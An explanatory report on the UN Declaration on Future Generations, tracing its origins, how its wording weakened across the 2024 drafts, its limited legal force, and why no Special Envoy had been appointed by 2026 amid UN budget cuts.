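# The UN Declaration on Future Generations and its follow-up, 2024 to 2026

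## Where did the idea of a UN declaration on future generations come from?

The Declaration on Future Generations is a political text in which the member states of the United Nations set out what they owe to people who do not yet exist. They adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. "Future generations" here means every generation still to come, so the term excludes children and young people alive today.

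The Secretary-General heads the UN's permanent staff and can publish reports, propose reforms and appoint envoys. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, decides what the UN adopts. António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, could propose a declaration, but only governments could negotiate and adopt one.

Governments answer at most to living people, and the Secretary-General answers to governments, so neither answers to people not yet born. The World Commission on Environment and Development, a UN panel under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, observed in 1987 that "future generations do not vote", hold no political or financial power and cannot challenge what the living decide. Ban Ki-moon, Guterres's predecessor, took up the passage in the UN report *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013).

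### Promises without an office

The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. The more specific idea of duties to people not yet born entered UN texts mostly through environmental politics. The Brundtland Commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs", and UN documents have repeated this definition ever since. In 1992 governments adopted the Rio Declaration, whose Principle 3 ties the right to development to meeting present and future needs equitably. In 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first international declaration devoted to the subject, the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. It covers the continued existence of humanity as well as the needs and freedom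 of choice of future generations.

The United Nations policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), which Guterres wrote for governments, counts at least 394 General Assembly resolutions that had mentioned future generations by January 2023. But Ban had found ten years earlier that treaties and declarations mostly mention future generations only in their preambles, which come before any commitments. No binding international instrument specifically obliged states to protect future generations.

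Campaigners wanted a UN office for future generations as well as statements about them. In 2011, the organisers of Rio+20, the UN Conference on Sustainable Development held in June 2012, invited proposals. Youth organisations and a campaign group, the Alliance for Future Generations, asked for a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations. Supporters partly modelled the role on the UN's existing High Commissioners for refugees and for human rights. The new commissioner would put long-term issues on the international agenda, give early warning of harm and report on what governments were doing.

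The idea had some government support and reached the first negotiating text, the "zero draft" of January 2012. Under that draft, states would "agree to further consider the establishment" of an ombudsperson or High Commissioner (quoted in Mason and Scheeberger, *After Rio+20*, 2012). This committed states only to considering the idea, and the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development called it "too weak" in *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012).

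The proposal for a High Commissioner for Future Generations was weakened during the Rio+20 negotiations. A number of countries asked for the paragraph to be deleted, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Why do we need an Ombudsperson for Future Generations?*. By 28 May the High Commissioner had become a "High-Level Representative", probably inside an existing UN agency and so without independence, according to Global Issues' *Activists Call for Creation of High Commissioner for Future Generations at Rio+20* (2012). Brazil, the host, then dropped the post from its compromise text, despite protests from campaigners such as Vincent (2012). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012), a specialist record of UN environmental talks, mentions a late request to restore the High Commissioner. Delegates settled for a sentence inviting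 the Secretary-General to write a report. Much of this history comes from disappointed campaigners, but the successive drafts support their account.

Ban delivered the report, which contains a good deal of philosophy, in August 2013. One passage discusses the British philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that policies change who comes to exist. If a country overhauls its energy system, people meet different partners and conceive children at different times, and after a century the population is made up of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. None of them can complain that another policy would have made their own life better. Ban offered the reply that the living can have duties even where nobody yet holds the matching right, and that some needs (health, subsistence, peace) will exist whoever is born.

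Another passage concerns discounting, the method economists use to convert future costs into present ones. The further off a loss is, the less it counts, and the discount rate determines how much less. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $4,700 today at a rate of 5.5 per cent a year, but about $249,000 at 1.4 per cent. Ban saw a solid case for the lower rates, arguing that the welfare of people alive today should not count for more than that of future generations.

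The report's survey of national experience was discouraging. Israel created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 with power to demand information from state agencies and comment on bills, but its parliament disbanded the body in 2007. Hungary established a commissioner in 2008 with authority to investigate complaints and enter property, but a broader human rights office absorbed the role in 2012.

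Ban then listed four options. A High Commissioner would do research and give advice, but would have no field offices and no right to demand reports from states. A special envoy would be a cheaper, fixed-term advocate. The third option was for states to make future generations a recurring item at the high-level political forum, the UN's main meeting on sustainable development. The fourth was to leave the matter to coordination among UN agencies. Ban recommended only that the forum consider these options in 2014. According to the 2023 United Nations brief, coordination among agencies made some progress and nobody pursued the other three.

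### *Our Common Agenda*

The idea of an envoy reappeared eight years later in a much larger document, the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). For the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member states had adopted a declaration with 12 commitments, including to protect the planet, listen to young people and prepare for future crises. They had also asked the Secretary-General to report back with recommendations within a year. Guterres responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, which drew on an anniversary survey of more than 1.5 million people and further consultations with governments, experts and civil society.

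The text refers to COVID-19 throughout. Guterres argued that the pandemic showed governments had failed to heed warnings, which cost far more than preparing would have, and had then competed for vaccines when they needed to share them. He warned that the pandemic "may pale in comparison to future challenges". Several proposals respond directly to these failures, including a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform for convening governments in a worldwide crisis. The pandemic explains less about the proposals on future generations. UNESCO had adopted a declaration in 1997 and Ban had suggested an envoy in 2013, so COVID-19 mainly made such proposals more urgent and brought them more attention.

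Guterres was careful to distinguish future generations from young people, and gave each group half of a chapter. For the 1.8 billion young people then alive, he proposed better political representation, education, jobs and a UN Youth Office. Future generations, by contrast, need others to act for them because they cannot protest, stand for office or describe their own needs. The two causes had overlapped before, when youth organisations led the campaign for a High Commissioner in 2012. In the 2023 United Nations brief, Guterres added that the young "should not bear the burden of advocating for our descendants" and deserved a seat of their own.

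Future generations, who are not represented, also outnumber the people alive today. *Our Common Agenda* puts the number of people yet to be born this century at 10.9 billion. The later brief puts it at more than 10 billion, most of them in countries that now have low or middle incomes. These figures count births, while the UN's similar figure of 10.4 billion is a projection of the world population in 2100.

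Guterres proposed four things on their behalf:

- A **Declaration on Future Generations** would build on the UNESCO text, specify duties to later generations and create a way for states to share good practice and monitor how their institutions handle long-term problems.
- A **Special Envoy for Future Generations** would represent people due to be born over the coming century, both within the UN and in dealings with governments.
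- A **Futures Lab** would pool work across the UN: assessing the future impact of major policies, bringing forecasters together, reporting on large trends and catastrophic risks, and helping governments that wanted to build the same skills.
- A **repurposed Trusteeship Council** would serve as a forum that deliberates on behalf of succeeding generations.

The last and boldest of these proposals was to repurpose the Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's six principal organs. The UN's founders created it to supervise territories on their way to self-government, and it suspended its work in 1994, when Palau, the last such territory, became independent. Guterres wanted to extend trusteeship to people who cannot yet act for themselves. The council would advise on global risks and on the long-term care of shared resources such as the high seas and the atmosphere. The envoy's early tasks would include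 exploring the change with member states.

Of the four proposals, Guterres presented the envoy and the Futures Lab as work for the UN's own staff, while the declaration and the Trusteeship Council were for member states to decide.

### From four proposals to three steps

Member states discussed *Our Common Agenda* more than 26 times in the General Assembly. Several delegations had reservations about the Trusteeship Council proposal, and Guterres conceded in the 2023 United Nations brief that it "did not find favour". The proposed declaration made more progress, and between June and September 2022 the ambassadors of Fiji and the Netherlands led consultations on it and produced an "elements paper". The paper defined future generations as those that do not yet exist and will eventually inherit the planet.

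Guterres published the brief on 9 March 2023. In his launch remarks (United Nations, *Secretary-General Launches ‘Our Common Agenda’ Policy Briefs on Delivering 2030 Agenda Promises*, 2023), he listed "three concrete steps at the global level": an envoy, a declaration and a permanent forum for governments. Aydoğan, Bonaccorsi and Schmidt (2023) count four steps, because the brief also has a heading for better use of foresight, science and data. By then the Futures Lab had become a network that the envoy could draw on.

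In this version, the envoy would advise and advocate but have no operational role. Guterres wrote that he intended to appoint one, and asked states to endorse the appointment in the declaration. He also recommended a Commission on Future Generations under the General Assembly, to take over the deliberative task once meant for the Trusteeship Council. Governments could use it to compare experience and discuss how to apply the declaration, but it would have no power to take decisions. He warned, reasonably given what had happened to Ban's options, that anything less than a standing body risked more "strong rhetoric" with no practical means behind it.

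During the consultations, governments had asked how duties to future generations would relate to duties to people already alive. Poorer states in particular might worry that they were being asked to postpone their own development. Guterres replied that "there is no trade-off". He argued that fighting poverty now helps both groups, because most future people will be born in today's poorer countries and poverty passes from parents to children. He also argued that foresight helps the living, since people alive in 2023 would have been better off if governments had cut emissions thirty years earlier or prepared for pandemics.

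This argument works well for policies such as schooling or pandemic preparedness, where the returns come within a lifetime, but it is too strong as a general claim. In the emissions example, people in 2023 would have gained from action in 1993, but the taxpayers and energy users of 1993 would have paid for it, and some of them would not have lived to see the benefit. Ban's report also favoured policies that serve both present and future generations, but it acknowledged conflicts between them more directly. It said that competition over limited resources "cannot simply be wished away" and asked that the poorest not be the ones to make sacrifices. The 2023 argument was easier for governments to accept, partly because it left open what they should do when the interests of the living and the unborn conflict.

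In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed a Summit of the Future, to coincide with the annual gathering of leaders in September 2023, and said its work could include a Declaration on Future Generations. The General Assembly agreed to hold the summit but, in resolution 76/307, set it for 2024. The summit held in September 2023, which Guterres called "the central event of 2023", was instead about the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Foreign ministers were due to meet that month to prepare for the Summit of the Future. In *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations*, a memo written for that meeting, Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues (2023) give the summit's new dates as 22 and 23 September 2024 and urge ministers to back an envoy and a forum as well as the declaration.

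## What does the Declaration commit states to, and what was removed in the drafting?

The Declaration is a few pages long, with a preamble, 10 guiding principles, 13 commitments and 9 actions. Most of it restates goals that the UN already had for people alive now. The actions contain nearly everything that affects how governments plan for the long term.

### The adopted text

The preamble to the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) keeps the definition of future generations from the 2022 elements paper. In it, states recognise an "intergenerational multiplier effect", meaning that what people today do or fail to do has magnified effects later, and resolve to act responsibly.

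The principles and commitments cover peace, human rights, poverty, gender and racial equality, Indigenous peoples, migration, education, health and the environment. Only three of the ten principles and four of the thirteen commitments mention future generations, and some of those mentions have little substance. The commitment on education covers schools, sport, vocational training and digital literacy, and refers to "the prospects of future generations" only at the end. One principle holds that persons with disabilities "of present and future generations" should be able to take part in decisions, although people who do not yet exist cannot take part.

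Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* had already made this complaint about the first draft. The youth charity wrote that most of the commitments had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats" facing future generations, and compared them to motherhood and apple pie. States give a kind of answer in the preamble, where they acknowledge that investing in peace, sustainable development and human rights is "the most effective way" to safeguard future generations. This is close to Guterres's claim that there is no trade-off, and it has the same weakness, because a government could honour most of the 13 commitments without asking how a policy affects people born next century.

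The actions are more specific to the subject. States agree to:

- use foresight (the structured study of possible futures), science and data in planning;
- strengthen national and global accounting, with impact assessments, better analysis of future risks and "encouraging the use" of measures of progress beyond gross domestic product (GDP);
- invest in preparing for global shocks, without leaving the poorest to carry a disproportionate share of the cost;
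- coordinate policies that affect future generations across ministries and levels of government;
- equip the UN to advise on the likely future effects of policies, and build long-term thinking into its own work.

Two further actions concern access to knowledge and cooperation with civil society, academia and business. The last action contains the only follow-up provisions: a review meeting, a report and a sentence on the Special Envoy. None of the other eight actions has a target, a budget or a deadline.

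### From zero draft to final text

Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica led the negotiations as co-facilitators, the ambassadors who chair UN talks and draft compromises. Jamaica had replaced Fiji as co-facilitator in March 2023. That spring the co-facilitators held three dialogues and found broad sympathy for the idea but little interest in negotiating before the Sustainable Development Goals summit in September, according to the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process for the Declaration on Future Generations*. They suggested nine guiding principles and recommended that talks begin in the next Assembly session.

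The co-facilitators issued the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* on 26 March 2024. Three revisions followed: *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* on 31 May, *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* on 2 July and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* on 13 August. The table tracks the main clauses through these drafts. An asterisk marks an option that the co-facilitators joined to others with "[and/or]", leaving states to choose.

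| Clause | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future generations' chance to thrive | "rights" | "ability" | "opportunity" | "opportunity" | "opportunity" |
| States' existing promises to them | "obligations" | "obligations" | "pledge" | "pledge" | "pledge" |
| Right to health | Future generations hold it | Future generations hold it | Future generations hold it | No holder named | No holder named |
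| Climate justice | "Guarantee" | Importance noted | Importance noted "for some" | Importance noted "for some" | Importance noted "for some" |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | "seeking a safer world without nuclear weapons" | Absent |
| Measures beyond GDP | "elaborating" an approach | Developing a "framework" | "using" | "using" | "encouraging the use" |
| Special Envoy | "Encourage"* | "Encourage"* | "Request"* | "Take note" | "Take note" |
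| Meeting | Annual forum or high-level meeting, with a review every five years* | As zero draft* | Review every five years* | One, in the 83rd session | One, in the 83rd session |
| Report | Annual* | Annual* | Periodic* | One | One |
| Regular Assembly agenda item | Yes* | Yes* | Periodic* | None | None |

*Back to the Future?*, a legal commentary on the summit, regrets the loss of the word "rights" in particular. Somebody can claim a right on its holder's behalf. States agree that the "opportunity" to thrive "must be ensured", but nobody can claim that opportunity from them. The clause on the right to health was the last to name future generations as holders of a right, and revision 3 removed that wording.

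Yet the word "rights" was itself new in the zero draft. The co-facilitators' 2023 issues paper had referred to a duty to preserve the "ability" of future generations to achieve sustainable development, and revision 1 returned to that word. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024), the co-facilitators made that revision by adjusting the text to phrasing common in the UN system and giving priority to points of clear consensus. That method alone could explain the change, since most international legal texts do not deal with human rights for people not yet born.

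*Back to the Future?* concedes that the adopted wording fits existing law. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a climate case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights based its reasoning on the state's duties, not on rights of future generations. Ban Ki-moon had taken a similar approach in his 2013 report. However, the Declaration does not set out states' duties clearly. States replaced "obligations" with "pledge" in revision 2, leaving a "responsibility" to safeguard "needs and interests".

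The phrase "guarantee climate justice" appeared only in the zero draft. Climate justice is the idea that those who did most to cause climate change owe something to those it harms most. But revision 3 added a principle that developing countries had wanted, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states must act on the environment and richer ones must do more. It stayed in the final text with a qualification about "different national circumstances".

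The wording on the envoy was strongest in revision 2, where states would "request" the appointment. States had not yet agreed to this, as the request was one of several unsettled options. The single text that the co-facilitators had to produce in August only noted the proposal for an envoy, and it replaced the recurring meetings and reports with one meeting and one report.

While these clauses weakened, the Declaration grew. The zero draft had 7 principles and 10 commitments. The final text has 10 principles and 13 commitments, with new paragraphs on persons with disabilities, racism and the role of families, among others. The number of actions stayed at 9. Revision 1 omitted the zero draft's Brundtland Commission formula on sustainable development.

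### What states wanted

The drafts carry no names, so one can only infer the origin of most changes from what governments said in public.

In July 2022 the Group of 77 (2022), a coalition of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China, argued that the Declaration should be based on the Global South's priorities because most future people will live there. Guterres later used the same fact to deny that there was a trade-off.

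The Group of 77 (2022) was blunter in its comments on the elements paper that September. It complained that the paper did not mention eradicating poverty or ending hunger, and asked for equity within generations as well as between them. It reaffirmed the territorial integrity and political independence of states. It also objected to putting "stakeholders" such as campaign groups on an equal footing with governments, which answer to their citizens. It asked the co-facilitators to delete the whole section containing the envoy proposal, arguing that such proposals needed a mandate from governments and that the section prejudged the negotiations.

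Much of this entered the text. Revision 1 acknowledged the "primary role and responsibility of governments". Revision 2 tied this to their constitutional frameworks and limited UN support to states that request it. Revision 3 added the right to development and the special challenges of African, least developed, landlocked and small island countries. The zero draft and revision 1 referred explicitly to territorial integrity, but revision 2 removed this, leaving a general reference to the UN Charter.

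Follow-up was the European Union's main concern. Its ambassador argued in July 2024 that without it, commitments to future generations would "end up meaning close to nothing". The *EU Statement* (2024) therefore backed the envoy, who would bring long-term thinking into all UN work, and a review every five years. The division was not simply between rich and poor countries. The United Arab Emirates aligned itself with the Group of 77 but still supported the elements of Guterres's 2023 brief, according to the UAE Mission to the UN. But a significant number of states were reluctant to create a permanent institution, citing its funding and structure, according to *Back to the Future?*. The wording "take note" looks like the compromise between the two camps.

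States also disagreed over how much weight to give human rights. *Back to the Future?* reports that several authoritarian governments, with support from the Group of 77, wanted to replace them with sustainable development, while Western states, especially in the EU, wanted more explicit rights language.

### Broken silence

On 13 August Brandt and Wallace (2024) put revision 3 under a "silence procedure", a UN practice under which the text would stand unless a delegation objected by 4 p.m. on 16 August. Objections from several delegations covered 20 paragraphs, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024).

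Surasky (2024), in *Broken Silence*, found objections to 11 of the 13 commitments and names the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the Group of 77 among the objectors. His list of states may be unreliable, because the same blog post wrongly names the United Kingdom, rather than the Netherlands, as co-facilitator. His list of disputed paragraphs is more informative. It includes gender equality, migration, nuclear weapons, climate and the meaning of "family", but not the clauses on future generations' opportunity to thrive or on the envoy. By then governments had settled or given up on the questions specific to future generations, and were repeating old arguments about other issues.

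The co-facilitators circulated a last version on 9 September and admitted that it did not have full consensus. Surasky (2024) reports in *Declaration on Future Generations* that one delegation still had concerns about the paragraphs on families and on peace and nuclear weapons, and another about those on historical injustice and migration. The co-facilitators did not name either delegation. The outgoing Assembly president passed the text to his successor, Philemon Yang of Cameroon, to finalise.

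The nuclear clause was removed during those two weeks. It had first appeared in revision 3, and the stronger wording of 9 September would have committed states to advance "steadfastly" towards a world free of nuclear weapons. In the final text they promise only to promote peace and resolve conflicts peacefully. The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records a debate on 7 October in which Egypt expressed "immense regret" at the deletion. In the same debate, Austria said that the migration paragraph conflicted with its national position but that it had joined the consensus anyway, and Canada regretted that sexual and reproductive health and rights were missing.

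The clause on historical injustice became stronger during the drafting. Revision 1 had states only "acknowledging past tragedies"; the final text also has them taking "effective measures to remedy" them. Surasky links this clause to former colonies' claims for reparations. Britain told the Assembly afterwards that nothing in the Declaration could affect the principle against applying international law retrospectively. The statement did not mention reparations, but claims for them are the most likely reason for it.

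### The vote on Russia's amendment

Russia made a final attempt to change the outcome on the morning of the summit, when its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, introduced an amendment to the Pact and its annexes, also on behalf of Belarus and Nicaragua. The amendment included a reference to the Charter's principle of non-interference in states' internal affairs, a statement that UN decisions belong to governments, and a call for the UN to avoid duplicating work. United Nations (2024) also lists Iran, North Korea and Syria among the countries behind the proposal.

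Vershinin objected mainly to the procedure. The resolution that set up the summit required governments to agree on the outcome in advance by consensus, and he argued that this had not happened. He added that delegations had never negotiated the Pact line by line, because the coordinators wrote successive drafts and decided what went in. Pakistan later made a milder version of the same criticism for a group of 16 countries that included China and Egypt, so the criticism had wider support than the amendment did.

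The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, proposed that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico seconded the motion, objecting that nobody had raised the amendment's text during the negotiations, which Venezuela disputed. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's (UN General Assembly, *3rd plenary meeting*, 2024). The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the attached Declaration without a vote.

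### Legal force and the meaning of "take note"

A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does. Several governments that disagreed about much else stressed this. The United Kingdom told the October debate that the Declaration "is not a legal document" and cannot impose obligations or liability. The United States understood the Pact and its annexes to create no rights or obligations under international law. At the summit, Vershinin had called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that".

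A text without legal force can still direct the UN's staff. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative American think tank, observed before the summit that officials treat such statements as instructions and use them to guide budgets and policy. How far this works depends on the verb. Two verbs in the Declaration's last action create work that someone has to do. States "decide" to hold a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and "request" a report from the Secretary-General for that meeting.

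States only "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a Special Envoy, which in UN drafting means they neither approve nor reject it. Guterres had asked them to endorse it. He could still make the appointment, because a Secretary-General can name envoys on his own authority. The wording had a practical effect, visible in the budget statement the Secretariat delivered just before the adoption. The statement covered the 2028 report, which would need extra money, and the meeting, whose cost was still unknown, but had no entry for an envoy.

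### Weak text or first step

*Back to the Future?* describes the whole summit as "a call to action without any intention of action whatsoever". The Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024) concludes that the Pact "fails future generations" because it lacks concrete targets on a sufficient scale and provides too little finance. That essay is mainly about climate and the planet's natural limits, and any text that 193 governments could accept would probably have been too weak by its standards. The legal critique is harder to answer because it compares the adopted text with the same negotiators' earlier drafts.

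Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, values the Declaration as the first intergovernmental agreement to enshrine the interests of people not yet born. This goes too far, because UNESCO adopted a declaration on future generations in 1997. The 2024 text is new in a narrower sense, in that world leaders adopted it through the General Assembly and set a date to review its implementation.

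States also agreed on a definition of future generations. Even *Back to the Future?* welcomes it, because legal writers have sometimes counted living children among future generations, and children in climate cases often stand in for people not yet born. The definition separates the two groups, so a government cannot meet a promise to future generations just by inviting young people to a meeting.

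## What has been carried out since 2024, and why is there still no Special Envoy?

As of December 2026, the UN still has no Special Envoy for Future Generations. Guterres and a senior aide each announced that an appointment was coming, and in May 2025 Guterres asked member states to fund an office. A budget committee reportedly rejected the request the next month, during a funding crisis, and Guterres has left the post vacant. The rest of the follow-up is cheaper and attracts less attention, and consists mainly of an online tracker, a network of officials that may not yet have met, and a group of sympathetic governments.

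### Two announcements

On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, told the Hamburg Sustainability Conference that Guterres would establish the post. Tilbury quotes him as saying that Guterres intended to appoint someone "in the coming weeks". Campaigners treated the matter as settled. In its account of the speech, *UN Representative Guy Ryder announces in Hamburg*, the advocacy group World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy took the announcement as a sign that Guterres saw enough global support for an envoy. A coalition co-led by an official from the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales offered to help design the role.

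In December 2024 Guterres requested $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact. According to the United Nations, the posts in that request were mostly for political affairs and digital technology, and none was for an envoy. States approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD. Since they funded only about a third of his request for work that the Pact called for, they were unlikely to be more generous with an envoy's office, a proposal they had only noted.

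Guterres repeated the promise anyway in March 2025, telling governments that he would appoint the envoy later that year, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025).

### The request for an office

The original version of the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), dated 28 May 2025, proposed $1,062,800 and five posts for an "Office of the Special Envoy of the Secretary-General for Future Generations". Tilbury describes the Special Envoy post as absent from the proposed budget, but that is true only of a later version.

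Two of the posts would be new. The other three would move from "extrabudgetary" funding, which comes largely from voluntary contributions, to the regular budget, which all member states must pay for. The staffing tables list the envoy as an Under-Secretary-General, the same rank as the heads of major UN departments.

The cost was about 0.03 per cent of the $3.71 billion Guterres proposed to spend, but the rank was more conspicuous. Outside the UN's political missions, the regular budget paid for 40 Under-Secretaries-General in 2025, and the envoy was the only one Guterres proposed to add.

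The Declaration's weak wording also affected how the budget document classifies the envoy's office. The document separates "new and expanded mandates", which are tasks that states have assigned to the UN through resolutions and decisions, from "other changes". Several increases connected with the Pact are listed under mandates, including $1.1 million for the department that handles political affairs and peacebuilding. The envoy's office is listed under other changes. Guterres's foreword presents the office as part of carrying out the Pact, but the budget does not treat it as something states had asked for, since they had only taken note of the proposal.

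### Who refused, and why

Adam Day of United Nations University, a research organisation within the UN system, gives the main account of the refusal. In *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, which the university published in October 2025, Day writes that a "Member State–led budgetary committee" rejected the post in June. Day does not name the committee or give its reasons. Tilbury gives the same account but lists Day's article as a source, so this is not independent confirmation.

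Under UN budget procedure, one committee is the most likely. Governments on the Committee for Programme and Coordination review work plans, but the UN's list of the documents before it in 2025, *Committee for Programme and Coordination*, omits the budget section that contained the envoy's office. The Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, negotiates the budget, but Guterres did not introduce the 2026 proposal there until the autumn.

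That leaves the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines requests for posts and money before the Fifth Committee does. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025) calls it the Fifth Committee's "technical subsidiary organ". "Member State–led" is an odd description of such a body, so the identification is probable at best. If it is right, the committee advised against the envoy's office in June, governments did not vote on it then, and Guterres could still have argued for it in the Fifth Committee.

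According to Day, the office was no longer in the proposed budget by early October. Guterres had by then revised the whole proposal. He told the Fifth Committee that he had mostly prepared the first version before launching UN80, his programme of reforms and savings (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates*). The United Nations put the new version at $3,238.2 million and 11,594 posts. That was 15.1 per cent less money and 18.8 per cent fewer posts than in 2025 (Global Issues, *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). On 30 December the General Assembly adopted a somewhat larger budget (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*).

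The UN's online tracker for the Pact marks the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals, due by 31 July 2025, as completed. According to the tracker, the appointment itself is "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and reforms, "pending further decisions by Member States".

That last phrase overstates governments' responsibility, since waiting was partly Guterres's decision. He did not need their consent to appoint an envoy, and he could have looked for donors, because the May budget had described three of the five posts as extrabudgetary. But an envoy who depended on donations would have been in a weak position from the start, and defying a budget committee over one post could have lost him goodwill that he needed for much larger reforms.

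### The cash crisis and UN80

The UN's budget is shrinking, and it is also short of cash. Each member state owes a share of the approved budget, but many pay late or not in full. At the end of 2024 they owed $760 million. That autumn, the UN had borrowed from its reserves and from the accounts of closed international tribunals to keep operating. In early 2025 it planned to hold back about $600 million of the year's spending. By the end of April it had received only half of what states owed for the year, the lowest share by that date in seven years.

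A budget rule makes the shortage worse. The UN has to return unspent money to member states as credits against their next bills, even if it left the money unspent because contributions arrived late. Guterres wanted to suspend the rule, under which $299 million was due back to states in 2026. In October 2025 he warned the Fifth Committee of a "race to bankruptcy". Even an approved post may stay empty, because the UN restricts hiring to save cash.

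Guterres launched UN80 on 11 March 2025, two weeks before he repeated his promise of an envoy. UN80 is a programme to find administrative savings, review the tasks that states have given the UN, and propose changes to its structure. It made appointing an envoy harder to defend, because Guterres would have been adding a top official while asking other offices to give up staff.

UN80 also gave governments a reason to put off the question of an envoy, although the part of it that has gone furthest in the Assembly has little bearing on the post. The Assembly set up an informal working group, led by Jamaica and New Zealand, on how states create and review mandates, and on 31 March 2026 it adopted a resolution on the "mandate lifecycle". Tilbury reports that none of this has led to an appointment. This is unsurprising, because the post has no mandate to review. States would first have to ask for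 the envoy or agree to pay for one.

### Would an envoy have improved UN80?

Day argues that the refusal was a mistake, and that the reforms themselves are a reason to appoint an envoy. Day observes that governments like saving money but few like UN80, which began from a need to cut about 20 per cent and has no wider vision. An envoy could start instead by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest global risks for future generations.

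Day argues that a reform driven by cuts offers no principle for choosing among the thousands of mandates states have given the UN. The UN may therefore make whatever cuts are easiest and face larger costs later. In human rights work and disaster response, for example, a saving this year could lead to much greater losses. An envoy could apply the UN's existing Common Principles on Future Generations and promote assessments of how each decision affects later generations, drawing on methods already used in Wales, the Netherlands and the International Monetary Fund. Day also thinks an envoy could open up a secretive process by insisting that reformers consult small countries and young people.

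Day is right that UN80 lacks a way to weigh later costs against present savings, but that does not mean the UN needs a new Under-Secretary-General to supply one. The principles already exist, and current budget staff could carry out the assessments if Guterres told them to. Day also concedes that an envoy could not directly influence the budget negotiations or make governments more ambitious. By the time Day's article appeared, Guterres had nearly finished his part of the reform and passed it to member states, so a new envoy would have arrived after most of the proposals were written.

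The main objections to adding senior posts during cuts are that it is unfair to the staff who are leaving and that the UN tends to respond to problems by creating new offices. Cost matters less, since $1 million would save very few of the jobs the UN is losing. Another concern is that small offices tend to grow. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* describes how the UN began with an Envoy for Youth who had very little authority, and how a 2022 Assembly resolution turned this into a full Youth Office under an Assistant Secretary-General. The paper presents this as a model for the envoy, but a government trying to shrink the UN could see it as a reason not to create the post.

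Even committed supporters of an envoy recognise that the timing is difficult. On the Declaration's first anniversary, the School of International Futures, a British charity that promotes long-term thinking in government, called for an appointment before the end of 2025. Its paper *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* argues that only an envoy can provide the leadership needed before the 2028 review, but concedes that this is not "a propitious time to make new appointments". The charity's handbook on carrying out the Declaration, summarised in its *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, still includes appointing an envoy among its five main recommendations.

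On balance, Day makes a better case for including long-term questions in the reform than for appointing an envoy. An envoy would be better suited to keeping governments' attention on the Declaration until 2028, which nobody at that rank is now doing full time.

### One report in four years

Governments have no duty to report anything before the 2028 review, and the Secretary-General owes only the one report prepared for it.

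The online tracker is the most specific source in the meantime, but its entry on the envoy shows its limits. The entry's only milestone is to have terms of reference and budget proposals "ready for consideration when relevant". The UN has done this, so the entry reads "Completed" although nobody holds the post. The milestone measures the UN's own preparations and does not show whether any government has changed a decision or how people not yet born might be better off.

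The Secretary-General also sends the Assembly an annual report on the work of the whole UN (document A/80/1 in 2025), but this general report does not replace a review of the Declaration. On 14 July 2026, the President of the Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the Pact. According to Tilbury, the meeting covered the Pact as a whole and reaffirmed the path towards the 2028 review.

None of this provides a baseline for judging progress in 2028. That would require knowing how many governments assessed the long-term effects of their policies in 2024, how they did it and how often the results changed a policy. If nobody collects this information before the Secretary-General's staff start drafting, the report will have to rely on examples that governments choose to send in.

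### Focal points, foresight and friends

Tilbury argues that the less visible work may matter as much as an envoy. The Secretary-General's Executive Office is responsible for setting up a network of "focal points", officials in each UN body who would bring long-term thinking into its ordinary work. The Office planned a first meeting for the first three months of 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. Tilbury, writing in August 2026, mentions only the plan and still calls the network "incoming", which suggests the network was not yet working.

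The UN Futures Lab Network trains UN staff in foresight. It is older than the Declaration, so it can help carry out the Declaration but is not a result of it.

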